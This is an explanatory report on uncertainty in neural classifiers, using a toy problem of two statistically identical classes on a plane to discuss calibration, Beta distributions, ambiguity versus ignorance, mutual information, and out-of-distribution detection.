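# Ambiguity and ignorance in neural classifiers: what to report far from the data when two classes are statistically identical

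## How a classifier turns data into probabilities

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a particle track "electron" or "proton". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and output a probability for each class. Uncertainty quantification is the study of how far to trust such outputs. It matters most where mistakes have serious consequences. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) gives driving and medical diagnosis as examples.

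Suppose two equally common classes produce exactly the same distribution of inputs, so that no input is evidence for either class. Near the training data, the right output is one half, and with enough data that answer is well supported. Far from the training data, one half is also a sensible output, but only because there is no data there to inform the answer. Distinguishing these two situations requires an additional method, since the output is the same in both.

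### Points on a plane

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, built a toy problem simple enough to work out by hand. Each data point is a position on a plane, labelled class 1 or class 2, and the two classes are equally common. The direction of a point from the origin is uniformly random in both classes, so it carries no information about the label. The distance from the origin, r, follows a gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers and has a single hump with a long right tail. In one version, class 1 has shape 3 and scale 2, for a mean distance of 6, and class 2 has shape 3 and scale 4, for a mean distance of 12. Class 1 points therefore tend to lie closer to the origin, but the two classes overlap considerably.

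Dividing one gamma density by the other shows that at distance r class 1 is 8e^(−r/4) times as dense as class 2. Bayes' theorem turns this ratio into the share of class 1 among points at that distance:

p(r) = 8e^(−r/4) / (1 + 8e^(−r/4))

This share is the class frequency, the fraction of points at distance r that would be labelled class 1 if we could draw endlessly many. It is 0.89 at the centre, 0.5 at about r = 8.3, and 0.05 at r = 20. If both classes have the same scale, the ratio is 1 at every distance, so the classes are statistically identical and the class frequency is 0.5 everywhere.

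The frequency of class 1 is one half everywhere because the data contain equal numbers of each label. With three class 1 points for every class 2 point, it would be three quarters everywhere. *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), warns that probabilities learned on one mix of classes are wrong for data with another mix.

### Logits, the sigmoid and softmax

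Someone who has only the data points does not have the formula for p(r), and a neural network is a way of approximating it. The network takes the two coordinates and passes them through several layers. Each layer multiplies its input by adjustable weights, adds adjustable offsets and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Out of the last layer comes a single real number t, the logit, which can take any value. The sigmoid function squeezes it into a probability:

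σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of one half, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of −5 gives 0.007. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so in the plane example the correct logit is ln 8 − r/4, which is linear in r. For identical classes, it is 0 everywhere.

A network with several classes has one logit per class. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. With two classes, each probability is the sigmoid of that class's logit minus the other's. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. For example, the logit pairs (0, 0) and (50, 50) both give each class a probability of one half, so the probabilities don't preserve any information that the overall level of the logits might have carried.

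### Why cross-entropy leads to class frequencies

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. If the network outputs probability q for class 1, the loss on a point is −ln q when its label is class 1 and −ln(1 − q) when its label is class 2, and the total loss is the average over the training points. For example, if q is 0.99, the loss on that point is about 0.01 when its label is class 1 and 4.6 when its label is class 2.

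Now take an input where the class frequency is p. The expected cost of an output q is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and its derivative is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). The derivative is negative below p and positive above it, so the only minimum is at q = p. In terms of the logit the derivative is simply q − p, which gives a mechanical picture of training: every class 1 label pushes the logit up with force 1 − q, and every class 2 label pushes it down with force q. If 70 of 100 labels at an input are class 1, the pushes balance at q = 0.7. For identical classes they balance at 0.5, where the expected cost is ln 2, about 0.69. An output of 0.9 there would have an expected cost of 1.20.

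The derivation assumes that the network can set q freely at each input. According to *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026), the true class probabilities are the unique minimiser provided that the model can represent them, which a rigid model may be unable to do. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) construct a one-dimensional example with one class uniform between −3 and 1 and the other uniform between −1 and 3. In the overlap, each class has frequency one half. Logistic regression applies a sigmoid to a straight line, so it cannot stay flat at one half and then jump to certainty at the edges. Its best fit slopes through the overlap and gives wrong probabilities.

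Very flexible networks can instead fit the training labels too closely. On a plane, almost no two training points coincide, so the observed frequency at each point is 0 or 1, and a large enough network can drive the training loss towards zero by memorising the labels. Błasiok and colleagues link the poor probabilities of an earlier generation of image classifiers to this kind of overfitting on small datasets. They argue that with very large datasets, reducing the training loss is almost the same as reducing the loss on fresh data. Identical classes are a hard test for flexible networks, because any departure from one half that they learn from the labels is noise.

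### Calibration

In practice p(r) is unknown, so people check a classifier's probabilities against outcomes. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Gopalan and Hu (2025) illustrate this with a weather forecast in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. On the days when a calibrated forecast gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. Formally, for every value v that the classifier outputs, the share of class 1 among the inputs that receive v must be v.

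Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between a classifier's output and the observed frequency of class 1. To estimate it, researchers usually sort test points into bins by output, take the mean output and the share of class 1 in each bin, and average the absolute differences, weighting each bin by its number of points. Suppose 400 test points fall in a bin with mean output 0.30 and a class 1 share of 0.35, and another 600 fall in a bin with mean output 0.80 and a share of 0.78. The ECE is then 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.032.

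A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. Gopalan and Hu note that a classifier which always outputs the average label is perfectly calibrated. On the overlapping gamma classes, a constant output of one half would be calibrated but nearly useless, while on identical classes it is the best possible classifier. Small changes in outputs near one half can also change the ECE sharply. Gopalan and Hu consider two inputs, one always in class 1 and the other never. If both outputs are exactly 0.5, the ECE is zero. Changing them to 0.5001 and 0.4999, each in the correct direction, raises it to almost 0.5. Binning does not fix this. The measured error is nearly 0.5 with an even number of equal bins, which puts a boundary between the two outputs, and zero with an odd number, which puts both in the same bin.

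Calibration and ECE are both averages over a distribution of inputs, and the test set normally comes from the same distribution as the training set. Grefsrud and colleagues point out that ordinary points dominate such global measures, which makes them insensitive to outliers. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise say that calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts how a classifier behaves once the data change.

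### Support and out-of-distribution inputs

The support is the region of inputs where the training distribution has appreciable probability. In the strict mathematical sense, the support in the plane example is the entire plane, because a gamma density never quite reaches zero. Points at large r are still rare. In a sample of 10,000 points from the two overlapping classes, about 640 lie beyond r = 20 and about 14 beyond r = 40. The expected number beyond r = 80 is 0.002.

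An input outside the support is out-of-distribution (OOD). Grefsrud and colleagues placed one set of OOD test points at distances r from 80 to 120 and another from 700 to 1,000. A classifier could output 0.999 for every input beyond r = 80, and only about one ordinary test set in 440 would contain a point that revealed it.

Training does not directly constrain the logit there either, because the loss is an average over training points and a region without points contributes nothing to it. The output depends on weights fitted elsewhere, though it is sometimes still correct. Grefsrud and colleagues found that, in the thin tails of the data, their neural networks followed the true class frequency almost perfectly for the gamma classes described above, but first undershot and then overshot it for a second pair of classes with different shapes. A likely reason is that ReLU networks are piecewise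 linear and so extrapolate in straight lines, while the correct logit is a straight line in r for the first pair and a curve for the second. Agreement in the tails thus depended on whether the networks' extrapolation matched the correct logit, which checks near the centre could not have shown.

### Counts and the Beta distribution

An output of 0.7 looks the same whether it rests on ten labels or ten thousand. Keeping the counts repairs this. Let ν be the unknown class frequency at some input, and let every value of ν between 0 and 1 be equally plausible at the start, which is a uniform prior. Suppose N labels arrive and s of them are class 1. The probability of those labels is ν^s (1 − ν)^(N−s), and rescaling this so that it integrates to 1 gives the Beta distribution Beta(1+s, 1+N−s). Its mean and standard deviation are

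mean m = (1 + s) / (2 + N)

standard deviation = √( m(1 − m) / (N + 3) )

| Labels at the input | Distribution of ν | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 1 of 1 in class 1 | Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 7 of 10 in class 1 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 700 of 1,000 in class 1 | Beta(701, 301) | 0.70 | 0.014 |

The Beta distribution is a second-order distribution, meaning a distribution over possible values of a probability. Its mean is the probability to use for the next label. Its standard deviation, or spread, measures how uncertain that probability still is. Very different counts can share a mean of one half but have different spreads. The sum of the two parameters, here N + 2, is called the concentration, and people often read it as an amount of evidence. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta to several classes. It has one parameter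 per class, and under a uniform prior each parameter equals 1 plus that class's count.

The prior steadies the estimate when labels are few. Grefsrud and colleagues show that without a prior, when the estimate is just the raw share s/N, a single class 1 label gives complete certainty, with a probability of 1 and zero spread.

Counting labels at a single input is an idealisation, because inputs on a plane hardly ever repeat. Any practical method therefore needs a rule for how much a label at one point counts as evidence about another. In a standard network, this rule is implicit in the architecture and training, and the network does not output a label count.

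### Ambiguity and ignorance

Ambiguity is the uncertainty that remains when the class frequencies at an input are known, because the input fits more than one class. Ignorance is uncertainty about those frequencies due to a lack of data. In a Beta distribution over the frequency of one class, a mean near one half with a small spread indicates ambiguity, and a wide spread indicates ignorance.

Ambiguity is technically called aleatoric uncertainty, and ignorance is called epistemic uncertainty. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) traces the terms to the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two together, counts class overlap as aleatoric. It adds that anyone who knew the exact class probabilities at an input would have no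 epistemic uncertainty there, even if several classes remained possible.

The line between ambiguity and ignorance depends on the model and its input features. A coin toss is the standard example of chance, yet, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues observe, someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the result better than by guessing. Gillis and Trappenberg treat the split as a modelling convention that varies with the model class and the features. Two classes that are identical on the plane might separate cleanly given a third coordinate, which would show that the apparent ambiguity came from a missing measurement. However, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that some randomness in fundamental physics is part of the theory itself, so a richer model would not remove it. When the features are fixed at two coordinates, the distinction is clear enough to use.

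Epistemic uncertainty does not always shrink with more data, although it is often defined that way. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty that is not aleatoric remains however much data is collected from the distribution where the model is used. A single observation obtained in another way would eliminate it. The same problem arises in a simple form far out in the plane. More points from the same two gamma distributions would practically never land at r = 700, so collecting them would not reduce the ignorance there, but labelling a few points deliberately placed there would.

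## Three states of knowledge behind a probability of one half

In 1982 the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin imagined a Miss Julie who can bet on three tennis matches. She knows both players in the first match very well, including their recent results and physical condition, and expects the match to be so even that chance will decide it. She has never heard of either player in the second match. In the third, she has heard that one player is excellent and the other an amateur, so everyone is sure the excellent player will win, but she does not know which player is which. In all three matches, she gives each player a probability of one half of winning.

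We will call the three matches the even match, the strangers' match and the mismatch. Under expected utility theory, which weighs each payoff by its probability, Miss Julie should treat all three bets the same way, because the stakes and the probabilities are the same. Gärdenfors and Sahlin thought that she could reasonably bet on the even match and decline the other two. The even match is a case of ambiguity, because she knows that the odds are even. The mismatch is a case of ignorance, because she does not know the odds, although she knows that each player's probability of winning is close to 0 or 1. In the strangers' match she does not even know how much ambiguity there is.

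A classifier can face a random label at one input and a fixed but unknown label at another. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* bases its proof on a problem with two possible inputs. All the training data come from the first input, where each label is the toss of a fair coin. At the second input the label is always the same, but a hidden coin toss decided which one. However large the training set, the correct probability for either label is one half at both inputs. More data could not improve that answer at the first input, but a single label observed at the second would settle the answer there.

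Economists use the word "ambiguity" for nearly the opposite of its meaning here. In a 1961 thought experiment, Daniel Ellsberg considered bets on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can justify this, since red and black would both need a probability below one half. Economists call the second urn ambiguous, and Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1983), in *Decision making with unreliable probabilities*, likewise connect "ambiguity" with uncertain probability estimates. In this report, the second urn is a case of ignorance and the first is a case of ambiguity.

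### Popper's penny

The philosopher Karl Popper published a related example in 1958 as the "paradox of ideal evidence". Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief gives an untested penny a probability of one half of landing heads. They then learn that a million tosses produced 500,000 heads, give or take 20, and still give the next toss a probability of one half. Popper concluded that the million tosses are irrelevant under this theory, and he took this as a refutation of it.

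Stigler (2024), in *Bayesian issues in the 1950s*, replies that Popper looked only at the mean of the belief. If the belief starts as the uniform distribution Beta(1, 1), its standard deviation is 0.289. After half a million heads and half a million tails, it is Beta(500001, 500001), which has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.0005. The statistician Jimmie Savage had already written to Popper that the states before and after the tosses also give different probabilities for two heads in a row.

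Popper had foreseen part of this reply, arguing that anyone who adds a second quantity, such as the weight of the evidence, has given up the idea that a single number can measure a belief. Stigler answers that Bayesian statisticians never held that idea, because they have reasoned with whole distributions since the eighteenth century. Both therefore accept that one number is not enough to describe a belief, and a classifier that outputs only a probability has the same limitation.

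### Splitting the predictive entropy

Beta distributions with a mean of one half can represent all three of Miss Julie's matches. Beta(5000, 5000) can represent the even match. It results from observing 4,999 labels of each class under a uniform prior, and about 95% of its probability lies between 0.49 and 0.51. The uniform Beta(1, 1) can represent the strangers' match. Beta(0.01, 0.01), which has more than 95% of its probability within 0.01 of either 0 or 1, can represent the mismatch.

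The usual way to separate ambiguity from ignorance in such a distribution starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty about a label:

h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.693 nats (one bit), when p is one half. It is also the lowest expected cross-entropy loss that any output can achieve when the class frequency is p.

If the class frequency is ν but the model outputs m, the expected loss exceeds h(ν) by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative:

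D(ν‖m) = ν ln(ν/m) + (1 − ν) ln((1 − ν)/(1 − m))

Now let ν vary according to the second-order distribution, and let m be its mean. The expected loss, h(ν) + D(ν‖m), is linear in ν because the logarithms of ν and 1 − ν cancel, so its average over the distribution is h(m). This gives

h(m) = E[h(ν)] + E[D(ν‖m)]

The left-hand side is the predictive entropy. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the usual measure of ambiguity. The second term, the mutual information between the label and the class frequency ν, is the usual measure of ignorance. It is both the average extra loss from not knowing ν and the average amount that one label would reveal about ν.

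For Beta(1, 1), the expected entropy is −2∫ν ln ν dν from 0 to 1, which is exactly 0.5. For Beta(a, a) with a whole number a, it is the sum 1/(a+1) + 1/(a+2) + … + 1/(2a). With a = 5,000, this sum is only 0.00005 below ln 2. The same formula, extended to fractional a, gives 0.016 for a = 0.01.

| State | Distribution of ν | Spread | Expected entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
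| Even match | Beta(5000, 5000) | 0.005 | 0.6931 | 0.00005 |
| Strangers' match | Beta(1, 1) | 0.289 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Mismatch | Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 0.495 | 0.016 | 0.677 |

The predictive entropy is 0.693 in every row because it depends only on the mean. The mutual information differs because one label would be much more informative in some rows than in others. A single class 1 label would move the mean to 0.50005 in the even match, 0.67 in the strangers' match and 0.99 in the mismatch.

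*Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) shows that mutual information is approximately half the sum over classes of each class probability's variance divided by its mean. For two classes with a mean of one half, this is twice the squared spread. The approximation gives 0.00005, 0.167 and 0.490 for the three rows, so it is accurate for narrow distributions and too low for wide ones.

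### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Miss Julie knows more about the mismatch than about the strangers' match, yet the mismatch has over three times the mutual information. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) make this their main objection to using mutual information as a measure of ignorance. They hold that such a measure should be largest for the uniform distribution, which people commonly use to represent knowing nothing, but mutual information is largest for an equal mixture of the certainties ν = 0 and ν = 1. They conclude that it measures conflict between hypotheses more than lack of knowledge. *JUCAL* compares such conflict to several doctors giving contradictory diagnoses, as opposed to several doctors who are each too uncertain to give one.

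They also object that mutual information changes when a distribution moves without changing shape. Their example compares a uniform distribution between 0.3 and 0.7 with one between 0.45 and 0.85. They give 0.04 bits for the first and 0.08 for the second, but direct integration gives 0.039 and 0.043. The objection is correct in principle, though the effect here is small. The objection does not affect the comparison between Miss Julie's matches, because their distributions all have the same mean.

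Spreading a distribution ν out around the same mean always raises mutual information. Entropy is strictly concave, so the expected entropy falls while the predictive entropy stays the same. Toure and Stephens and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) both repeat the mistaken complaint that mutual information can fail to rise. Wimmer and colleagues' supposed counterexample goes from an equal mixture of 0.45 and 0.95 to the uniform distribution. That changes the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, and mutual information rises anyway, from 0.168 to 0.193 nats.

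The same reasoning weakens the main objection of Wimmer and colleagues. Replacing each value ν of a uniform distribution with 1 with probability ν, and with 0 otherwise, produces the equal mixture of 0 and 1. Each replacement has average ν, so the mixture is more spread out than the uniform distribution but has the same mean. Any measure that always rises with such spreading must therefore be larger for the mixture. Wimmer and colleagues require a measure to be largest for the uniform distribution and never to fall under such spreading, or, in a stricter version, always to rise. No measure can be largest for the uniform distribution and also meet the stricter requirement.

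Variance runs into the same conflict. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose it as a replacement for mutual information, and it has the advantage of not changing when a distribution shifts. But it is larger for the equal mixture of 0 and 1 (0.25) than for the uniform distribution (0.083). Sale and colleagues acknowledge that the demand for a maximum at the uniform distribution is controversial. The differential entropy of the second-order distribution, −∫f ln f, where f is its density, does meet that demand. It is 0 for Beta(1, 1), −3.9 for Beta(5000, 5000) and about −94 for Beta(0.01, 0.01). But by that measure Miss Julie is least ignorant about the mismatch, where she cannot name the favourite, and this seems a worse problem than the one the measure solves.

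Another proposal compares hypotheses in pairs instead of comparing each with the mean. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) uses the average KL divergence between two independent draws from the second-order distribution. The motive, as Gillis and Trappenberg explain, is that the standard split assumes the averaged prediction is the true one, which is doubtful when it comes from only a few networks. For Beta(a, a), the pairwise measure is 1/(2a), which gives 0.0001, 0.5 and 50 nats for the three matches. The order is the same as before, but the gap between the strangers' match and the mismatch is far larger. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, place both measures in a family of nine, which differ in the model that makes the prediction and in how they approximate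 the unknown true model.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, derive measures of uncertainty from a choice of loss and argue against starting from a list of desirable properties. Logarithmic loss leads to mutual information and squared loss to variance, so the two measures can disagree without either being wrong. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also starts from the loss in the decision at hand. It adds that mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty more data would eventually remove, and that the estimate can be far off. The two-input problem is an extreme case, because the mutual information at the second input stays at ln 2 no matter how much data comes from the first.

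A more serious problem is that expected entropy, the other half of the split, is a poor guide to ambiguity when ignorance is large. For the strangers' match it is 0.5 nats, 72% of the total, so on the standard reading most of Miss Julie's uncertainty is ambiguity. She has no grounds for that conclusion, because the true ambiguity could be anything from 0 to 0.693 nats. Wimmer and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained image classifiers on increasingly large random samples of the same datasets. The ambiguity in the images did not depend on the sample size, but in three of four experiments the estimate of it started high and fell as the sample grew.

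When the mean is one half, the choice between mutual information and spread matters little for separating ambiguity from ignorance, because both measures are tiny for the even match and much larger for the other two. The dispute is mainly about how to rank the strangers' match against the mismatch, and *JUCAL* recommends usually treating both cases simply as high ignorance in practice.

### Intervals of probability

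A uniform distribution over ν can also represent knowledge. If someone draws a coin from a jar in which the biases are known to be spread evenly between 0 and 1, Beta(1, 1) describes the coins in the jar. Miss Julie has no such information about the strangers. Wimmer and colleagues raise this as a general doubt about using probability distributions to represent a lack of knowledge.

Imprecise probability avoids the problem by keeping a set of possible probabilities without weighting them. The even match has the interval [0.5, 0.5], and the strangers' match has [0, 1]. In the mismatch, only values at or near 0 and 1 are possible, but the shortest interval containing them is also [0, 1]. An interval therefore distinguishes ambiguity from ignorance, but not the strangers' match from the mismatch.

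Intervals can justify Miss Julie's caution. Suppose a ticket costs 0.45 and pays 1 if a chosen player wins. In the even match its expected profit is 0.05. With the interval [0, 1], the expected profit could be anything from −0.45 to 0.55. Someone who judges each bet by its worst expected profit would buy the ticket for the even match and refuse it for the other two.

Data can narrow an interval if the set of priors is not too large. For example, suppose the set contains all Beta priors with a concentration of 2, whatever their mean. After N labels, of which s are class 1, the posterior means range from s/(N + 2) to (s + 2)/(N + 2). With no labels, the interval is 0 to 1. With five labels of each class it is 0.42 to 0.58, and with 4,999 of each it is 0.4999 to 0.5001. If the set included Beta priors of every concentration, the interval would stay at 0 to 1 after any amount of data. The limit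 on concentration is therefore an assumption, much as the uniform prior was.

*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) measures ignorance as half the greatest distance between any two members of the set. If the distance is the difference in the probability of class 1, the measure is 0 for [0.5, 0.5] and 0.5 for [0, 1]. It depends only on the interval's width, so it avoids the objection about moving a distribution.

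### What a single probability cannot show

According to *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), an agent that reports one precise probability has no epistemic uncertainty by construction, because it acts as though it knew the odds exactly.

Let q(x) be the probability that a model outputs at input x, and let g be any function that turns this probability into a score for detecting OOD inputs. If q(x) is one half both inside and outside the support, the score is g(1/2) everywhere. Any threshold then flags either every input or none, so the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ordinary one, with ties counting half. Here every comparison is a tie, so the area is 0.5, the same as for guessing. This holds whether the score is the entropy, the larger of the two class probabilities, or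 the output of a second neural network whose only input is q(x).

Real outputs scatter around one half, but a similar limit applies. Suppose a detector flags an input whenever the output falls in some set A. Its detection rate is the probability that the output for an OOD input falls in A, and its false-alarm rate is the same probability for an ordinary input. The difference between these rates cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two output distributions, which is the largest such difference over all sets. If the outputs have the same distribution inside and outside the support, this distance is zero and the detector does no better than chance.

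If the outputs scatter differently inside and outside the support, a detector can use the difference, but its direction may not be the expected one. For example, a network might output exactly one half inside the support and 0.9 outside it. The usual rule, which treats high entropy as a sign that an input is OOD, would then rank every OOD input as safer than every ordinary one, and the area under the ROC curve would be 0. Reversing the rule would give perfect detection, but choosing to reverse it would require knowing beforehand that the network became overconfident outside the support.

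The limit applies only to scores computed from the final probability. A score computed from the logits can still use their overall level, which softmax discards. Separately trained networks can also disagree at an input where their average output is one half, but averaging their outputs before computing the score removes that disagreement.

### Training towards uniform outputs

Some methods show the network examples of OOD inputs during training and penalise any departure from a uniform output on them. With two classes, the total loss is

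average of −ln(probability of the correct label) over the training data
+ λ × average of [−½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q)] over the OOD examples

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is lowest when q equals the class frequency, and the second when q is one half. If the classes are easy to separate, these targets differ: the network should be nearly certain on ordinary inputs and undecided on OOD ones, so entropy can tell them apart.

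If the classes are identical, both targets are one half. A network that ignores its input and always outputs one half minimises both terms, for a total loss of (1 + λ) ln 2. The OOD examples therefore do not train the network to treat familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently. Better examples, more of them or a larger λ would not change this. The extra term can still improve predictions, for instance by moving the output for an input far from the data from 0.99 to one half. But as it moves such outputs towards one half, they approach the case in which every output is one half and detection is at chance.

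Partly overlapping classes have the same problem in part of their support. In the gamma example from the previous section, the class frequency is 0.89 at the centre, which gives an entropy of 0.35 nats. An OOD output of one half has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so entropy distinguishes OOD inputs from inputs at the centre. At r = 8.3, however, the class frequency is one half, so the correct output is the same as the one the network learns for OOD inputs.

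In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) criticize earlier methods because high entropy could come from either class overlap or an input far from the training data. They propose networks that output a Dirichlet distribution, whose spread can differ between the two cases even when its mean does not.

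## What a model should report when two classes are identical

Let π be the base rate of class 1, meaning its share of all the data, and let f(x) be the density of inputs at x, which is the same for both classes. Bayes' theorem gives

P(class 1 | x) = π f(x) / (π f(x) + (1 − π) f(x)) = π

The classes' shared density cancels in Bayes' rule wherever it is positive, so the class probability there equals the base rate. If the classes are equally common, that probability is one half.

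The lowest achievable error rate is min(π, 1 − π), which a rule reaches by always picking the more common class. For a base rate of three quarters, that is one quarter. For a base rate of one half, every rule is wrong half the time, whether it gives a constant answer, guesses at random or is very overconfident, so accuracy cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one. On 10,000 test points, any model will score between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time. Cross-entropy is more informative, because only an output of one half reaches its minimum of 0.693 nats.

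### What calibration fixes and what it leaves open

On most problems, many classifiers are calibrated. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) describes two extremes, a classifier that outputs the base rate for every input and one that outputs the true class probability at each input.

When the classes are identical, the two extremes coincide, and no other classifier is calibrated. The label is independent of the input, so among the inputs that receive an output v, the share of class 1 is π whatever v is. Calibration requires that share to equal v, so v must equal π. For the same reason, the exact ECE is the average distance between the output and π.

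Calibration thus completely determines the output inside the support, but it does not constrain outputs elsewhere, because it is an average over the input distribution. Even inside the support, it does not constrain the spread, because it compares the labels only with the mean.

Where the data density is zero, Bayes' theorem gives 0/0. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, by Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, points out that the class probability is then undefined, and so is its entropy, the usual measure of ambiguity. A network still produces an output there because it accepts any input of the right size. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives the example of feeding pictures of clothing to a classifier of handwritten digits.

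The gamma densities on the plane never reach zero, so the formula still gives one half at r = 100, but that answer applies only if the point came from the same source as the training data. If both classes have shape 3 and scale 2, the probability that this source produces a point beyond r = 80 is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. If one input in a billion comes from somewhere else, such as a faulty sensor, and always lands beyond r = 80, then a point there is about 280,000 times as likely to come from the faulty sensor as from the original source. The training data contain no information about how labels and sensor faults are related.

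### The target: a constant mean and a changing spread

For two equally common identical classes, a model should report a mean of one half everywhere, with a spread that depends on how many labels bear on the input. If N relevant labels are evenly split, the standard deviation formula for the Beta distribution under a uniform prior reduces to

spread = 0.5 / √(N + 3)

This spread is 0.049 for 100 labels and 0.005 for 10,000. Outside the support, where N is zero, it is 0.289, the spread of the uniform prior. Another prior would give a different value, such as 0.151 for Beta(5, 5).

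Applying the formula on the plane requires deciding which labels are relevant to each input. One simple choice is to count the labels in a ring one unit wide around the origin. With 10,000 training points, and shape 3 and scale 2 for both classes, this gives the following targets.

| Distance of the ring from the origin | Expected labels in the ring | Target spread |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,346 | 0.014 |
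| 20 | 11 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 100 | practically none | 0.289 |

The exact numbers depend on the width of the ring, because a wider ring would hold more labels and lower the spread. The mean will not be exactly one half. If 4 of the 11 labels at r = 20 are class 1, which can easily happen by chance, the mean is 0.38. That is within one spread of one half, so the reported uncertainty is correct.

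A model can get this wrong in two opposite ways. It can report a low spread everywhere, so that its estimate of one half looks as certain at r = 700 as at r = 4. Grefsrud and colleagues observed this in one of their methods and warned that it could lead to overconfidence. A model can also report a high spread on ambiguous inputs even where it has plenty of training data, which makes familiar inputs look unfamiliar. Mukhoti and colleagues describe how this happens in DUQ, a method that scores an input by its distance from the nearest class centre in the network's internal representation. An input that fits two classes lies between their centres, and because DUQ's score falls exponentially with distance, the input can score as low as one unlike anything in the training data.

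### The case against near-zero spread outside the support

Reporting a high spread on familiar inputs is plainly wrong, because the labels that would justify a low spread are there. It is less obvious that a low spread outside the support is wrong, since the mean of one half is a sensible answer. The argument that it is a failure has five premises:

1. The training data contain no labels from the region, so they do not determine the class frequency there by themselves.
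2. No justified assumption about how the labels arise fills that gap.
3. A spread near zero means that the class frequency is almost certainly close to the stated mean.
4. A model should not report more certainty than its data and justified assumptions support.
5. Some decisions depend on the spread, so misreporting it can do harm.

The first four premises imply that the model is overconfident, and the fifth implies that the overconfidence matters.

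To make the third premise concrete, suppose the belief has a spread of 0.005 around one half, which corresponds to Beta(5000, 5000), and someone then collects 100 labels in the unfamiliar region, all of them class 1. The mean moves only from 0.5 to 0.505. Starting from the uniform distribution, the same labels would move it to 0.99. A near-zero spread is therefore a strong claim, and if it is wrong, the model will need many labels to correct it.

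Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* observes that a predictor can pass every calibration check while this kind of uncertainty remains, and that recalibration cannot remove it.

The second and fifth premises are the most open to dispute. There is also a dispute about whether the spread should measure uncertainty outside the support.

### Perhaps the labels never depend on the input

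Suppose 10,000 labels show no relation to the input anywhere in the support. It seems reasonable to conclude that the label does not depend on the input, and to extend that conclusion to new regions. On this view, all 10,000 labels are relevant everywhere, and a spread of 0.005 at r = 700 is correct.

The evidence for a constant frequency within the support can be very strong. For example, we can divide the plane into ten rings with 1,000 labels each and compare the hypothesis that all the rings share one unknown frequency with the hypothesis that each has its own, using a uniform prior for every unknown frequency. If the classes are identical, typical data favour the shared frequency by a factor of about ten billion.

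But a third hypothesis is that the frequency is constant inside the support and different outside it. This predicts the training labels exactly as well as a constant frequency everywhere, so no amount of training data can favour one hypothesis over the other. For example, a medical test might fail to separate two diseases in mild cases but separate them clearly in severe ones. If the training data contain only mild cases, the labels will look unrelated to the test result, however many mild cases are added.

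The choice between these hypotheses therefore rests on prior belief. Let w be the prior probability that the frequency outside the support is unrelated to the frequency inside, in which case any value is equally plausible. With probability 1 − w, the two frequencies are the same. After many training labels, the belief about the outside region is a mixture of a narrow peak at one half and a uniform distribution, and its spread is approximately

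0.289 × √w

The spread is 0.20 for w = 0.5 and 0.029 for w = 0.01. It falls below 0.01 only when w is less than about 0.001. A near-zero spread is therefore justified only for someone who was almost sure, before seeing any data, that the frequency would not change outside the support.

Sometimes that confidence is warranted. For example, a model might predict from a patient's age whether a clinical trial assigned them to the drug or the placebo. If researchers assigned patients by tossing a coin, the probability of each is one half at every age, including ages that the trial has not yet enrolled. The second premise of the argument is then false, and a near-zero spread is correct for anyone in the trial.

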